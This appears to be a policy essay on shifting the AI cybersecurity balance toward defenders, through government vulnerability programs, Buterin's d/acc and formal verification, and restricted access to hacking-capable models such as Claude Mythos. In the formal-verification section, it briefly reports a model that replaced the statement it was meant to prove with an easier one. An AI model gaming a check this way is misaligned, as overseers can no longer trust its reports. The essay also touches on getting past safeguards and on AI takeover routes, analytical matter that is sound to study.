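# Policies to Favor Defenders in AI Cybersecurity: Government Programs, d/acc, Defender-First Access and Open-Weight Models

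## Finding and fixing software flaws with AI: US government programs from Executive Order 14110 to 2026

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker could use to do something the owner did not allow. An exploit is a program or method that uses such a flaw, and a patch is a software change that removes the flaw. Finding vulnerabilities used to take specialists weeks of reading and testing code. AI models can now do much of that work for anyone who runs them, whether to fix the flaws or to break in.

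Two flaws in PHP, made public in October 2026 and together named PHP2Shell, show the path from discovery to attack. PHP is a programming language used, by some estimates, on more than 70 percent of websites. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, traces the history of one flaw to 2024, when PHP had its first outside security audit in several years. The maintainers knew of no way to use the flaw to take over someone else's server, and every repair they considered risked breaking existing programs, so the work stalled and restarted for months. In 2026 outside reviewers scanned PHP with AI services from Anthropic and OpenAI. On August 11 a researcher at the security firm Calif reported both flaws, and OpenAI and the security firms Wiz and Trail of Bits found the same ones in their own audits. The security team at the PHP Foundation, the nonprofit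 that supports the language, made the repair its top priority, but it still took ten weeks.

The foundation had given the patch to software distributors in advance so that they could update their customers as soon as the news came out. But word leaked early when Calif mistakenly published a video of its exploit. The foundation also says the distributor Chainguard shipped the repaired version hours before everyone else could get it. Chainguard did not answer Greig's request for comment. Anyone with both the old and repaired versions can compare them to find the flaw. The patch gap is the time from when a repaired version is available until users install it, and for PHP it will be long. The foundation released emergency patches on October 21, but only for version 8.2 and later, and researchers at Cisco Talos estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never receive one.

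Attackers first tried to exploit PHP2Shell on October 17, days before patches were released, according to Arghire (2026) in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*. By October 26 one laboratory's decoy servers and network sensors had recorded more than 50,000 attack requests from 70 countries, but nobody had reported widespread successful exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Three days later Greig (2026), in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, cited at least six successful exploitations seen by the monitoring firm GreyNoise and a report by the security firm Dream of 24 breached firewalls. In November Arghire (2026), in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*, described another flaw that reopened the same route. It was still unclear on December 3 whether the October alarm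 had been an overreaction, and Irei (2026) put that question to readers in *PHP2Shell postmortem*.

The same skill serves attackers and defenders because an auditor who wants to prove that a flaw matters has to find it, reach it from outside and use it to run commands, which is most of what an attacker does. Dream found traces of Claude Code and of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi in the firewall campaign, which it attributed to a Chinese actor. An attacker then needs only one exploit that works on one unrepaired machine, while a defender has to write a patch that breaks nothing else and install it on every machine. Once installed everywhere, though, a single good patch stops every attacker from using that flaw. The offense-defense balance is how hard it is to attack successfully compared with how hard it is to defend.

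Four approaches are meant to shift that balance toward defense. Governments run or fund programs that use AI to find and repair flaws in software the public depends on. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argues for defensive accelerationism (d/acc), which means speeding up technologies that favor defense and do not concentrate power. AI developers give defenders early or privileged access to frontier models, the most capable models of their time. Policy on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, determines how freely both attackers and defenders can use AI outside a developer's control.

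### Executive Order 14110 and the two pilots

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. The order listed the ability to automate "vulnerability discovery and exploitation" against many targets as one mark of a dangerous AI model, but it also directed two departments to test AI for defense. Section 4.3(b), published in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), made the Secretary of Defense responsible for national security systems and the Secretary of Homeland Security responsible for the rest. Within 180 days, by late April 2024, each had to plan, conduct and complete an operational pilot that used AI, "such as large-language models," to help discover and repair vulnerabilities in critical government software, systems and networks. Within 270 days of the order, each had to report to the president's national security adviser on the vulnerabilities found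 and fixed and the lessons learned.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security that protects civilian networks, ran the civilian pilot from late 2023 to early 2024. The department delivered CISA's report to the White House on July 26, 2024, the deadline. To finish in time, CISA had narrowed the task to whether products that use AI, including large language models, detect vulnerabilities more effectively than products that do not. It considered only products available by December 31, 2023, and tested them in security assessments of federal partners' networks and in a controlled environment.

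CISA reported in its fact sheet, *Pilot for Artificial Intelligence Enabled Vulnerability Detection*, that AI worked best as a supplement to existing tools rather than a replacement. In some cases, analysts needed substantial time to learn the new products for a gain that "may be negligible." Some of the tools also behaved unpredictably, in ways that were hard to troubleshoot.

These findings are hard to assess because the fact sheet omits the products' names, their detection rates, and the number of vulnerabilities found or fixed. Biden's order had called for a description of those vulnerabilities in the report to the White House. CISA's comparison was also narrower than the order, since it covered only detection and Biden had asked for help with repair as well.

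There is less to report about the Defense Department's half. GovCIO's *Agencies Meet Key AI Goals Amid Call for More Experimentation* relayed a White House release of April 29, 2024, which listed the creation of pilots for AI to find and address vulnerabilities in software "for national security purposes" as a completed goal. The article gives no tools, test settings or results. It would be odd to publish a description of flaws in military software, so the lack of detail is poor evidence about how well the pilot went.

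The larger problem with the CISA result is that the products came from 2023, when a language model in a security tool mostly commented on code that an analyst gave it. The leading systems of 2026 are agents that search a whole codebase, run the program, write a test to trigger the suspected flaw and try again if the test fails. PHP offers a before-and-after comparison. The 2024 auditors and the maintainers who read their findings did not see how the flaw could lead to control of a server. Two years later, several teams with AI tools found the same two flaws, and their reports made the full impact clear. The comparison is rough because skilled people took part in the later audits and may have known where others had looked. Even so, the gain from AI-assisted review over those ten weeks was not negligible.

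The finding about the time analysts need to learn a tool may be less outdated than the other two, because that time depends on the agency, its staffing and its training as much as on the model inside the product.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

While CISA was testing tools it could buy, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the military, was paying people to build new ones. It announced the AI Cyber Challenge in August 2023, held a semifinal in August 2024 and held a seven-team final in August 2025. Each team built a system that had to work without human help. DARPA planted vulnerabilities in real open-source programs and had the systems search the code. Teams earned points for finding a flaw, proving it with an input that triggered it, and supplying a patch that fixed the flaw without breaking the program.

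In the final, by DARPA's count, the systems found 54 of the planted vulnerabilities, more than three quarters of the total, and patched 43. In the semifinal a year earlier, they had found 37 percent. The systems in the final also found 18 vulnerabilities that nobody had planted and supplied patches for 11 of them. Each task cost about $152 on average. Team Atlanta, a group centered on the Georgia Institute of Technology, won the first prize of $4 million. The finalists agreed to release their systems as open-source software.

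These results are not directly comparable with CISA's, because CISA tested whether a product on the market would help its own analysts, while the challenge tested whether a purpose-built machine could do the job alone. Planted flaws are easier to score than natural ones but may also be easier to find, so the 18 real flaws are better evidence. The challenge also rewarded repair, which CISA's pilot left out. A maintainer who receives a tested patch has much less to do than one who receives only a report. At $152 a task, a public agency could afford to examine many small projects that no company would pay to audit.

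The scoring could not capture the kind of problem that delayed the PHP repair. The maintainers had several possible repairs but could not agree which would do the least damage to other people's software. A test suite that checks whether one program still runs does little to help with that decision.

### After the revocation: from Executive Order 14144 to Gold Eagle

President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. Four days earlier, Biden had signed another order on cybersecurity, which Trump did not revoke. Section 6 of that order, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14144* (2025), would have continued the earlier work. It gave the Secretary of Energy 180 days from the end of DARPA's challenge to launch a pilot with private companies on using AI to defend energy infrastructure, which could include vulnerability detection and automatic patch management.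 It gave the Secretary of Defense 270 days to set up a program that used advanced AI models for cyber defense. Other provisions told science agencies to fund and open up datasets for cyber defense research and to prioritize research on topics such as the security of AI-written code. The defense, homeland security and intelligence agencies were told to handle flaws in AI software through their existing vulnerability management systems.

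Trump amended the order on June 6, 2025, through Executive Order 14306. The amendment kept the provisions on access to existing datasets and on handling flaws in AI software, both with a deadline of November 1, 2025. It dropped the energy pilot and the Defense program, the two provisions that would have used AI on live systems, before either was due.

A year later, the administration returned to the idea on a larger scale with *Executive Order 14409* (2026), "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security," which Trump signed on June 2, 2026. The order frames AI as both a strategic asset and an emerging means of attack, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) says the order directs agencies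 to prioritize defending national security, military and civilian federal systems. CISA must issue binding directives to speed up the defense of the civilian systems, according to a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The order also calls for voluntary government review of frontier models before release.

Its most novel part is a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities. The Secretary of the Treasury had 30 days to form it, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA. The Secretary was also to work in "voluntary collaboration" with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, according to the text quoted by the law firm Paul Hastings. Steptoe, another law firm, says the clearinghouse coordinates software scanning to prevent conflicting efforts, finds vulnerabilities, checks that reported ones are real, sets priorities for repair and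 coordinates the distribution of patches.

On July 14, 2026, the administration announced that the clearinghouse was already operating under the name Gold Eagle. According to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, the Treasury houses it with support from the Pentagon, Homeland Security and CISA, and open-source software providers take part. In its launch statement, the White House (2026) said that Gold Eagle had begun to take in and prioritize vulnerabilities from across industries and to coordinate the verification of scans. The statement did not give the number of vulnerabilities received, confirmed or patched, so outsiders cannot tell whether the clearinghouse shortens the time between a report and an installed patch.

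PHP2Shell was the kind of case where a clearinghouse would be useful, because four parties examined the same code, a small team had to repair it, and distributors worldwide had to wait and then release the fix together. Greig's account of the disclosure, which draws on the PHP Foundation's statement, does not mention Gold Eagle. This omission is weak evidence, since a government body could have helped out of sight and Gold Eagle was about a month old when Calif made its report. The coordination visible to the public was among private parties, and it worked well for weeks before breaking down in the last two days.

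### Should governments do this work?

Part of the case for government programs is that governments own systems only they can repair. They can also require that patches be installed, which most private efforts lack the authority to do. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell flaws exploited*, reported that CISA added both PHP flaws to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities on October 26 and gave federal civilian agencies until October 29 to fix them. No AI company can give that order. But CISA has no authority over most of the world's PHP servers either, so for their owners the catalogue is only advice.

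A second reason is that software is shared. Thousands of companies and agencies depend on PHP, and each has reason to hope that someone else will pay to maintain it. The 2024 audit happened because a public body, Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, commissioned it. The PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025) reports that the audit ran for two months and that budget constraints narrowed its scope. The argument for public money is therefore strong, and the sums are small next to the cost of an emergency that took hundreds of websites offline in a day. But the argument supports paying maintainers as much as buying AI. The audit did its job in 2024, but afterwards PHP had too few people who knew the code deeply and no way to settle their disagreement.

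Intelligence agencies may also know which flaws foreign services are already using, and a clearinghouse that includes the NSA could prioritize those flaws without revealing how anyone knows. CISA's catalogue entries for the PHP flaws named no victims and described no evidence. The best public evidence at the time came from three decoy servers, and their operator, Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity, pointed out that their configuration favored the attack. CISA may have relied only on that evidence, or it may have known much more. Outsiders had to take the deadline on trust, which is a drawback of using secret intelligence to set priorities.

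Critics can first argue that government programs move too slowly. The CISA pilot was quick by government standards, but its findings still reached the White House seven months after the cutoff for the products it tested. Federal purchasing usually takes longer than a pilot, and a department that spends a year or more choosing a tool will install one that has fallen behind. Politics can add to the delay. One president ordered two programs in Executive Order 14144, and the next cancelled them within five months. DARPA partly avoided the problem because it paid for results and let the teams choose their models, so they could switch whenever a better one came out.

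The pilot's "negligible" gains are a weaker objection than they look because of the pilot's age, as explained above. A more lasting objection is that AI has made reports easy to produce, but a few maintainers, many of them volunteers, still have to read and judge them and repair the flaws. The PHP team set everything else aside and still needed ten weeks for two flaws, and a follow-up flaw in November gave it more work on the same part of the code. If Gold Eagle sends hundreds of confirmed vulnerabilities to teams of that size, the result will be a list of unrepaired flaws. The order tasks the clearinghouse with checking reports first, removing duplicates and ranking the rest, which would help, though tested patches like those DARPA rewarded would help more.

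Keeping such a list is dangerous. Each party that learns of a flaw early is another possible source of a leak, and in the PHP case the leaks came from companies on the defenders' side. A central store of unpatched vulnerabilities in the country's critical infrastructure would be among the most valuable things a foreign intelligence service could steal. The NSA's involvement is a further worry because the agency both protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones, and it has kept vulnerabilities secret for use in those break-ins. In 2017, criminals and foreign states used EternalBlue, one of the agency's leaked exploits, in attacks that spread around the world. Participation in Gold Eagle is voluntary, and companies that take part will want to know who may see a report before a patch exists and whether anyone may exploit the flaw in the meantime.

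## Vitalik Buterin's defensive accelerationism (d/acc) and its program for cyber defense

Gold Eagle and similar programs need an authority that sets priorities and holds a list of unrepaired flaws. Vitalik Buterin wants security that doesn't depend on such an authority. He introduced d/acc in November 2023 in the essay *My techno-optimism*, a month after the investor Marc Andreessen published a manifesto in favor of technology and markets. Buterin shared much of Andreessen's enthusiasm but thought that the direction of progress mattered as well as its speed. The name plays on "e/acc", or effective accelerationism, a movement that wants to speed up technology in general. The "d" can stand for defense, decentralization, democracy or differential.

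Buterin argues from history that free government does best where defense is easy, because people who can protect themselves have little need for a strong ruler. The examples include Switzerland and Zomia, the highlands of Southeast Asia, where mountains helped communities stay independent. In *d/acc: one year later*, Buterin (2025) expects that where attack is easy, a war of all against all will be followed by rule by the strongest. By the same reasoning, a more secure internet gives governments less reason to invade privacy to chase each hacker.

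The examples illustrate the claim but don't test it, and medieval castles are an obvious counterexample. They were excellent defenses, but they made the peasants around them no freer. Buterin accepts this, writing that the defense d/acc seeks is "not like the lords and castles of medieval feudalism." Defense helps freedom only if ordinary people can afford it, which is why d/acc also aims for technologies that don't concentrate power.

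"Differential" comes from differential technology development, the principle of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones so that the protection arrives first. This older principle comes from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to work out how to do the most good, and researchers at the University of Oxford set it out at length in 2022. Buterin added the condition about power. A worldwide surveillance system might count as protective under the older principle, but it would not meet d/acc's condition.

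Many technologies can be used for both attack and defense, which makes them hard to classify. Buterin acknowledges this but argues that "freedom" also has unclear boundaries and is still a useful idea. His argument works better for vaccines than for AI that finds vulnerabilities, because attackers and defenders use such AI in nearly the same way. The case for d/acc is stronger for tools that do little for an attacker, which include most of the cyber tools Buterin recommends.

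Buterin separates cyber defense from info defense by how easily reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is. They can easily agree when someone breaks into a digital wallet, but they may not when someone posts a disputed claim about an election, so defending against such claims has to include some way of forming a shared judgment. Fraud falls in between, because a wallet's warnings about suspicious payments depend on a judgment about what counts as a scam.

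### Tools that limit the damage

The 2023 essay names several kinds of tools for cyber defense. Each closes off one route and leaves others open.

| Tool | How it helps | What an attacker can still try |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Secure chips in phones | A small separate system guards the owner's keys even if someone takes over the rest of the phone | Trick the owner into approving a bad transaction |
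| Browser sandboxing | A web application cannot read arbitrary files on the computer | Find a second flaw, in the browser itself |
| Hardened operating systems (GrapheneOS for phones, QubesOS for desktops) | Stronger barriers make a flaw harder to exploit or confine the intruder to one compartment | Attack the layer that all compartments share |
| Login with a hardware device | A stolen password is no longer enough | Take over a session after the owner has logged in |
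| Zero-knowledge proofs | Users prove a fact, such as being a citizen of a country, without revealing who they are, so a service has less data to lose | Exploit a bug in the proof software |

The first three protect people from flaws that nobody has found yet, which no scanning program can do. A sandbox around a web server could have limited what an intruder reached through PHP2Shell, though it would not have repaired PHP.

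Buterin cites cryptocurrency as evidence that strong defense is possible. Anyone who could break into users' wallets could anonymously steal hundreds of billions of dollars, yet most of that money has remained safe for over a decade. Few other systems have offered attackers so large a reward for so long. But almost all of this record predates AI that can search code for flaws at scale, and cryptocurrency owners have an unusually strong reason to pay for security.

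Most open-source software has no such owners, and d/acc makes the problem worse because avoiding central control rules out many of the usual ways to charge for software. Buterin's latest proposal is "deep funding." Jurors answer small questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third. Competing AI models then estimate the answers for the full network of software dependencies, and the system gives more weight to models that better match the jurors. Money would follow those dependencies to obscure components that popularity votes overlook. Deep funding would help projects like PHP, though it was still new when Buterin described it in 2025.

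### Three rival positions and the problem of time

In the 2025 essay, Buterin contrasts d/acc with three positions that each drop one of its elements. The first is decentralized acceleration without a preference for defense. Buterin thinks this may prevent a dictatorship by one group, but where attack is easy, it leaves a constant risk of catastrophe or of someone gaining permanent power by offering protection. The second is defensive acceleration under central control. Buterin objects that the central authority may itself be the source of danger, and cites government-funded virus research that may have caused the Covid pandemic. The third is decentralized defense without acceleration. Buterin objects that delay does great harm and that, without totalitarian enforcement, whoever cheats most gets ahead.

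The criticism of the 2023 essay that Buterin found most compelling came from AI safety researchers. They argued that d/acc might work if strong AI were fifty years away, but that human-level AI might be three years away and superintelligence another three. In that case, building defenses would not be enough, and governments would also have to slow down the dangerous work. Buterin offered no plan for slowing it in 2023, but proposed two in 2025.

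One is legal liability, which Buterin would place first on the users of AI, because they decide what it does. He also supports liability for the companies that develop or offer it, because they can pay. More unusually, he suggests holding liable the owners or operators of any equipment that an AI takes over, for example by hacking, while carrying out a catastrophically harmful action. This would give everyone who runs a computer a reason to secure it.

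In the case of PHP2Shell, many owners of vulnerable PHP servers may never install the patch, and they now bear little of the harm that a hijacked server does to others. Liability would make them pay for upgrades, and perhaps for maintainers. But no owner could have installed the patch before its release, so a fair rule would need a standard of care, such as a deadline for installing a patch once it appears. A small business could not pay for a catastrophe, so the rule would probably work through insurers who refuse to cover neglected machines. Buterin's version applies only to catastrophes, so it would give owners little reason to patch unless they or their insurers took that remote risk seriously. It also cannot be enforced against militaries, which Buterin considers the most likely culprits in an AI disaster.

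If liability were not enough, Buterin would want the world to be able to carry out a "soft pause" that would cut available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years at a critical time. Industrial AI hardware, but not consumer computers, would contain a chip that lets it run only if it receives weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The same signatures would authorize every device, so the signers could not shut down one country's machines and spare another's.

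The plan fits awkwardly with the rest of d/acc. Since all three signatures are necessary, any one of the three bodies could stop industrial AI everywhere by declining to sign. Buterin argues that an all-or-nothing switch is hard to abuse for private advantage, and that merely having it does developers little harm. A pause would also cut defenders off from the large models they use to find and repair flaws, while attackers could keep using smaller models on exempt computers. A pause might still be justified to stop a runaway superintelligence, but it would be a poor response to ordinary hacking.

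Both measures only delay the danger. Buterin expects that in about five years, a laptop will be able to do whatever a supercomputer can do today. The delay has to be used to build defenses that still work when everyone has the dangerous capability. For software, the most ambitious of these is formal verification.

### Formal verification and the small secure core

Formal verification means writing a mathematical proof that a program has a stated property, in a form that a computer can check. Buterin (2026) explains it in *A shallow dive into formal verification*, published on May 18, using a program of a few lines that computes the Fibonacci numbers (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on), where each number is the sum of the two before it. The stated property is that every third number is even and the others are odd.

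A test could run the program for the first thousand numbers and look. The proof covers all of them, three at a time. The first three are odd, odd and even. Suppose that any later group of three follows the same pattern. Then the next three numbers are:

- odd + even = odd
- even + odd = odd
- odd + odd = even

So the next group and every group after it also follow the pattern. Buterin writes the program, the property and the proof in Lean, a programming language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before.

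A security property has the same form. One team has stated that anyone who could tell the messaging app Signal's session keys from random ones just by eavesdropping could also solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. Proofs can also show that two programs always give the same results. An AI can then write a very fast program that is hard for people to read and prove it equivalent to a slow, readable one.

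Formal verification is decades old, but the labor it required kept it rare. The standard example is seL4, the kernel (the small central part) of an operating system. Verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). Language models suit this work because their mistakes do little harm. The checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again, as Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction*. A person still has to read the statement that was proved. Buterin once found that a model had replaced the statement it was supposed to prove with an easier one.

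In the 2026 essay, Buterin divides software into a small secure core and a large, less trusted edge, rather than expecting all of it to be verified. Edge programs, many of them written by AI, may be full of bugs, but they run in sandboxes with only the permissions they need. The core grants those permissions and protects the user's money and data. Engineers keep the core as small as they can and use the gains from AI to prove it correct. Buterin's candidates for such cores include operating system kernels, Ethereum and, for some purposes, the hardware itself.

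This design is the basis for Buterin's disagreement with people who think AI has ended the defender's advantage online. They believe a defender must now keep spending more on AI than the attacker does. Buterin answered in a post that EtherWorld's *Vitalik Buterin Predicts AI-Secured Blockchain Future* reproduces: "I have a much more optimistic take." He expects a hard transition, after which defenders will be in a better position than before. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, reached a similar view from its own bug hunting, which did not use formal verification. The two sides disagree about whether defenders can ever finish securing a program. They can for a property that someone has proved, because no amount of computing will find an exception to a true theorem. Attackers and defenders must still compete on spending over anything the theorem doesn't cover, and each change to the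 program requires a new proof.

Buterin also lists many ways a verified program can still be unsafe. Sometimes engineers verify only part of a system. In November 2025 a programmer reported that libcrux, a cryptographic library with verified components, produced different keys on different machines from the same input, because of a faulty routine in a part where the proofs were incomplete. Sometimes the statement being proved, or the model behind it, is wrong. Researchers found in 2011 that CompCert, a verified compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions), could emit a number too large for its field, because its model of the processor set no limit on the size. An attacker may also be able to work out a secret key by measuring a device's power use over hundreds of thousands of encryptions, even though the proof about the program is still true. And no proof can establish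 that a program does what its users want, because nobody can write that down completely.

### The proofs for 123 libraries

Five months later, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described a large trial of the optimistic view. Working with the company Theorem, Anthropic used its model Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from Google's OSS-Fuzz project, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026). OSS-Fuzz runs small test programs that feed a library huge numbers of odd inputs to try to make it crash.

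Claude turned those tests, which try many inputs, into theorems that cover every input below a size limit. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that at 239 starting points in the libraries, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash or memory error, on any input under 64 megabytes. The proofs average about 600,000 lines for each compiled program of about 18,000 instructions, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that years of random testing had missed, including a memory flaw in libexpat, a widely used library that reads XML files.

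Verification has required less human effort since seL4, but the two projects proved different kinds of things. The seL4 team proved that the kernel does what a detailed specification requires. For most of the 123 libraries, Claude proved only that certain uses do not crash, so a library that returns the wrong answer or accepts a forged password could pass. The theorem does not cover functions that the test programs never call. It also applies to programs compiled for RISC-V chips and running in a mathematical model of Linux, while most servers use x86 chips.

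That last gap may close soon. Eight days later, the security firm Zellic and its partner V12 announced what they believe is the first published proof to cover an ordinary x86 Linux program from start to finish. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) says that x86 is notably harder to model. Both projects work on compiled code, so they don't need to trust the compiler, which was the weak point in the CompCert case. But in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) objects that people must still trust the models of the chip and of Linux, and wants engineers to stop calling software "verified" without naming the properties they proved. Keles adds that a mistake in the definitions behind a proof may go unnoticed, whereas anyone can check a bug report.

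The missing specifications will probably be harder to supply than the missing chip. The rule "do not crash" applies to nearly every program, so Claude could take it from existing tests without knowing what each library was for, but a rule like "only the account's owner may read this file" depends on what the designers meant by an owner. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) say in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has already moved from writing proofs to choosing what to prove and how to model it. Some specifications already exist, however. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression tool, follows the published standard for its format.

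The hundreds of bugs again raise the problem of tools that help both attackers and defenders. When a proof fails, the reason is often a real flaw, so an attacker could start the same process and exploit the flaws it exposes without ever finishing the proof. The defender gains more in the end, because a finished proof rules out flaws of that kind, but until then both sides have a better way to search for them.

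People then have to install the verified software. Galois, a company that specializes in formal methods, argues in *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* that if verification scales, security may no longer depend on racing to patch. Verification would remove many future races, but it would not help PHP servers whose owners never update, because they would not install the verified version either. The seL4 kernel has had its proof since 2009, yet most computers still run unverified kernels. Moving to a new kernel means adapting everything that runs on it, and few owners will pay for that until keeping the old one costs them more, which is the best argument for Buterin's liability rule. For the near term, *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends starting with widely used programs of under 200,000 lines that have concrete plans for adoption, and using other measures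 where code is larger or time is short.

### Weak points outside the proof

Buterin lists three ways an AI might take over the world: it could hack computers, create a plague, or persuade people to trust it or to distrust each other. Completely secure software would block only the first, and only hacking has a defense that resembles a mathematical proof. Against a new virus, defenders have to make and distribute vaccines, filters and tests, while the attacker may need to release it only once. Persuasion is even harder to defend against, because people may not agree that an attack is happening. Buterin supports work on all three, but progress against hacking is weak evidence about the other two, and AI could favor defenders in software but attackers in biology.

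A further objection is that d/acc may get no second chance. *My techno-optimism* describes a common pattern in which one generation of technology causes a problem and the next fixes it, as happened with air pollution and the ozone layer. Buterin makes an exception for superintelligent AI, which might leave no survivors to fix the problem. The verified core has a smaller version of the same weakness, because if it fails, everything that relies on it fails at once. Buterin raises the possibility, which he considers unlikely, that ten verified versions of Ethereum's software could share a fatal flaw because they all met the same mistaken specification. Checking the core in several independent ways before anyone relies on it would reduce the risk. The soft pause helps only if there is a warning, because someone has to decide to withhold a signature.

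Buterin seems not to have taken a public position on AI companies' decision in 2026 to restrict their best hacking models to selected defenders. The 2026 essay names one such model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos, as an example of the threat but does not discuss who should have access. Its argument gives reason to be suspicious of such restrictions, since Buterin wants internet security to rest on code that anyone can check instead of on trust in a few powerful organizations. But verifying code takes time, and giving defenders a head start is one way to gain time.

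## Giving defenders access first: differential access, Project Glasswing and Trusted Access for Cyber

Defenders get a head start when they can use a capability before attackers can use it freely. In May 2025, Shaun Ee and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, described how AI developers could create that head start. They called the strategy differential access, which means shaping who can use AI cyber capabilities so that defenders gain more than attackers. They complained that developers asked how criminals might misuse a model but seldom asked which defenders needed it. Refusing everyone is also risky, because a hostile state may build or steal a similar model while defenders have nothing comparable.

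Ee and colleagues proposed three tiers of access. Under Promote Access, a developer offers low-risk capabilities widely and may let anyone download the model. Under Manage Access, the developer checks who its users are and gives some of them more access than others. A maker of phone operating systems might get the full model, while a security researcher might get help with test exploits but not with planning an attack. Deny by Default is for models that could give a small criminal group the abilities of a state. Only a few defenders could use such a model, or the developer could run it for them and report the flaws it found. The two stricter tiers require a closed model, which users can reach only through the developer's service, so that the developer can monitor, refuse or ban them.

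To choose a tier, the developer first rates the model's skills on a scale from 0 (none) to 6 (those of a well-resourced state). The model's overall rating is its highest score, so a model with a 2 in one area and a 5 in another is a 5. The developer then sets a goal, such as securing widely used open-source libraries, and rates possible users on how safely they could handle the model and how many others depend on them. A water utility might score low on safe handling but high on how many depend on it, so the developer might help it through the companies that supply its security tools. These ratings take judgment, and a skill such as writing exploits is highly valuable to both attackers and defenders.

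One of the four example schemes is a "rapid response force" of organizations whose software billions of people use. At that scale, it is too slow to find flaws after release and wait for users to install patches. The AI developer would therefore give a small, trusted group early access to its model so that members could find flaws in their products before releasing them. Members would accept identity checks and monitoring, and the developer might remove unrelated dangerous skills, such as biology, from their version of the model. A year later, Ee and Kraprayoon noted in *Beyond Glasswing* (2026) that their examples of such organizations, Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, were all partners in a real program of this kind.

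### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026. It considered its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, too good at hacking for general release, so it shared the model with more than 40 organizations. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and JPMorganChase among the first partners. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits. Once the credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $125 per million of output, according to SoftwareReviews' *Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*. The partners also agreed to share their findings and best practices.

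Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that, by May 22, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model rated 6,202 of its findings as high or critical. Six outside security firms, with some help from Anthropic, checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,587 were real, though only 1,094 were as serious as the model had estimated. One of the real flaws was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used on billions of devices. It would have let an attacker set up a convincing fake of a bank's website.

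Repairs came much more slowly. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. Many of the reports were recent, and Anthropic's policy normally gives maintainers 90 days before it publishes a flaw. But some maintainers had asked the company to send reports more slowly because they could not keep up.

Mozilla had no such trouble with Firefox, fixing 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 while testing Mythos Preview. That was more than ten times as many as it found in version 148 with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand* puts that total at more than 20 times Mozilla's monthly average and quotes Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley: "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively." Mozilla has paid engineers who know the code, and most copies of Firefox update themselves. Many of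 the projects Anthropic scanned depend on volunteers and cannot control when users install new versions.

Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to the program, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2, 2026). On August 21, it put a successor, Mythos 5, into its code-scanning product and started a $35 million fund for open-source security, as it announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

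Anthropic had meanwhile moved from restricting a whole model to restricting a version with fewer safeguards against harmful use. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) introduced two versions of one underlying model on June 9. Fable was open to everyone but had strong safeguards, and a weaker model answered requests that touched on dangerous topics. Selected defenders got Mythos, which had some of the safeguards lifted. Anthropic released the current versions on November 9 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). They keep this arrangement, and organizations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can now apply for Mythos. Because the public and the vetted defenders use the same underlying model, an attacker who gets around Fable's safeguards gains much of what the defenders have.

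### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI opened its program, Trusted Access for Cyber, to a wider group from the start, launching in February 2026 with automated identity checks for individuals. In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams that protect critical software. The company said it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves."

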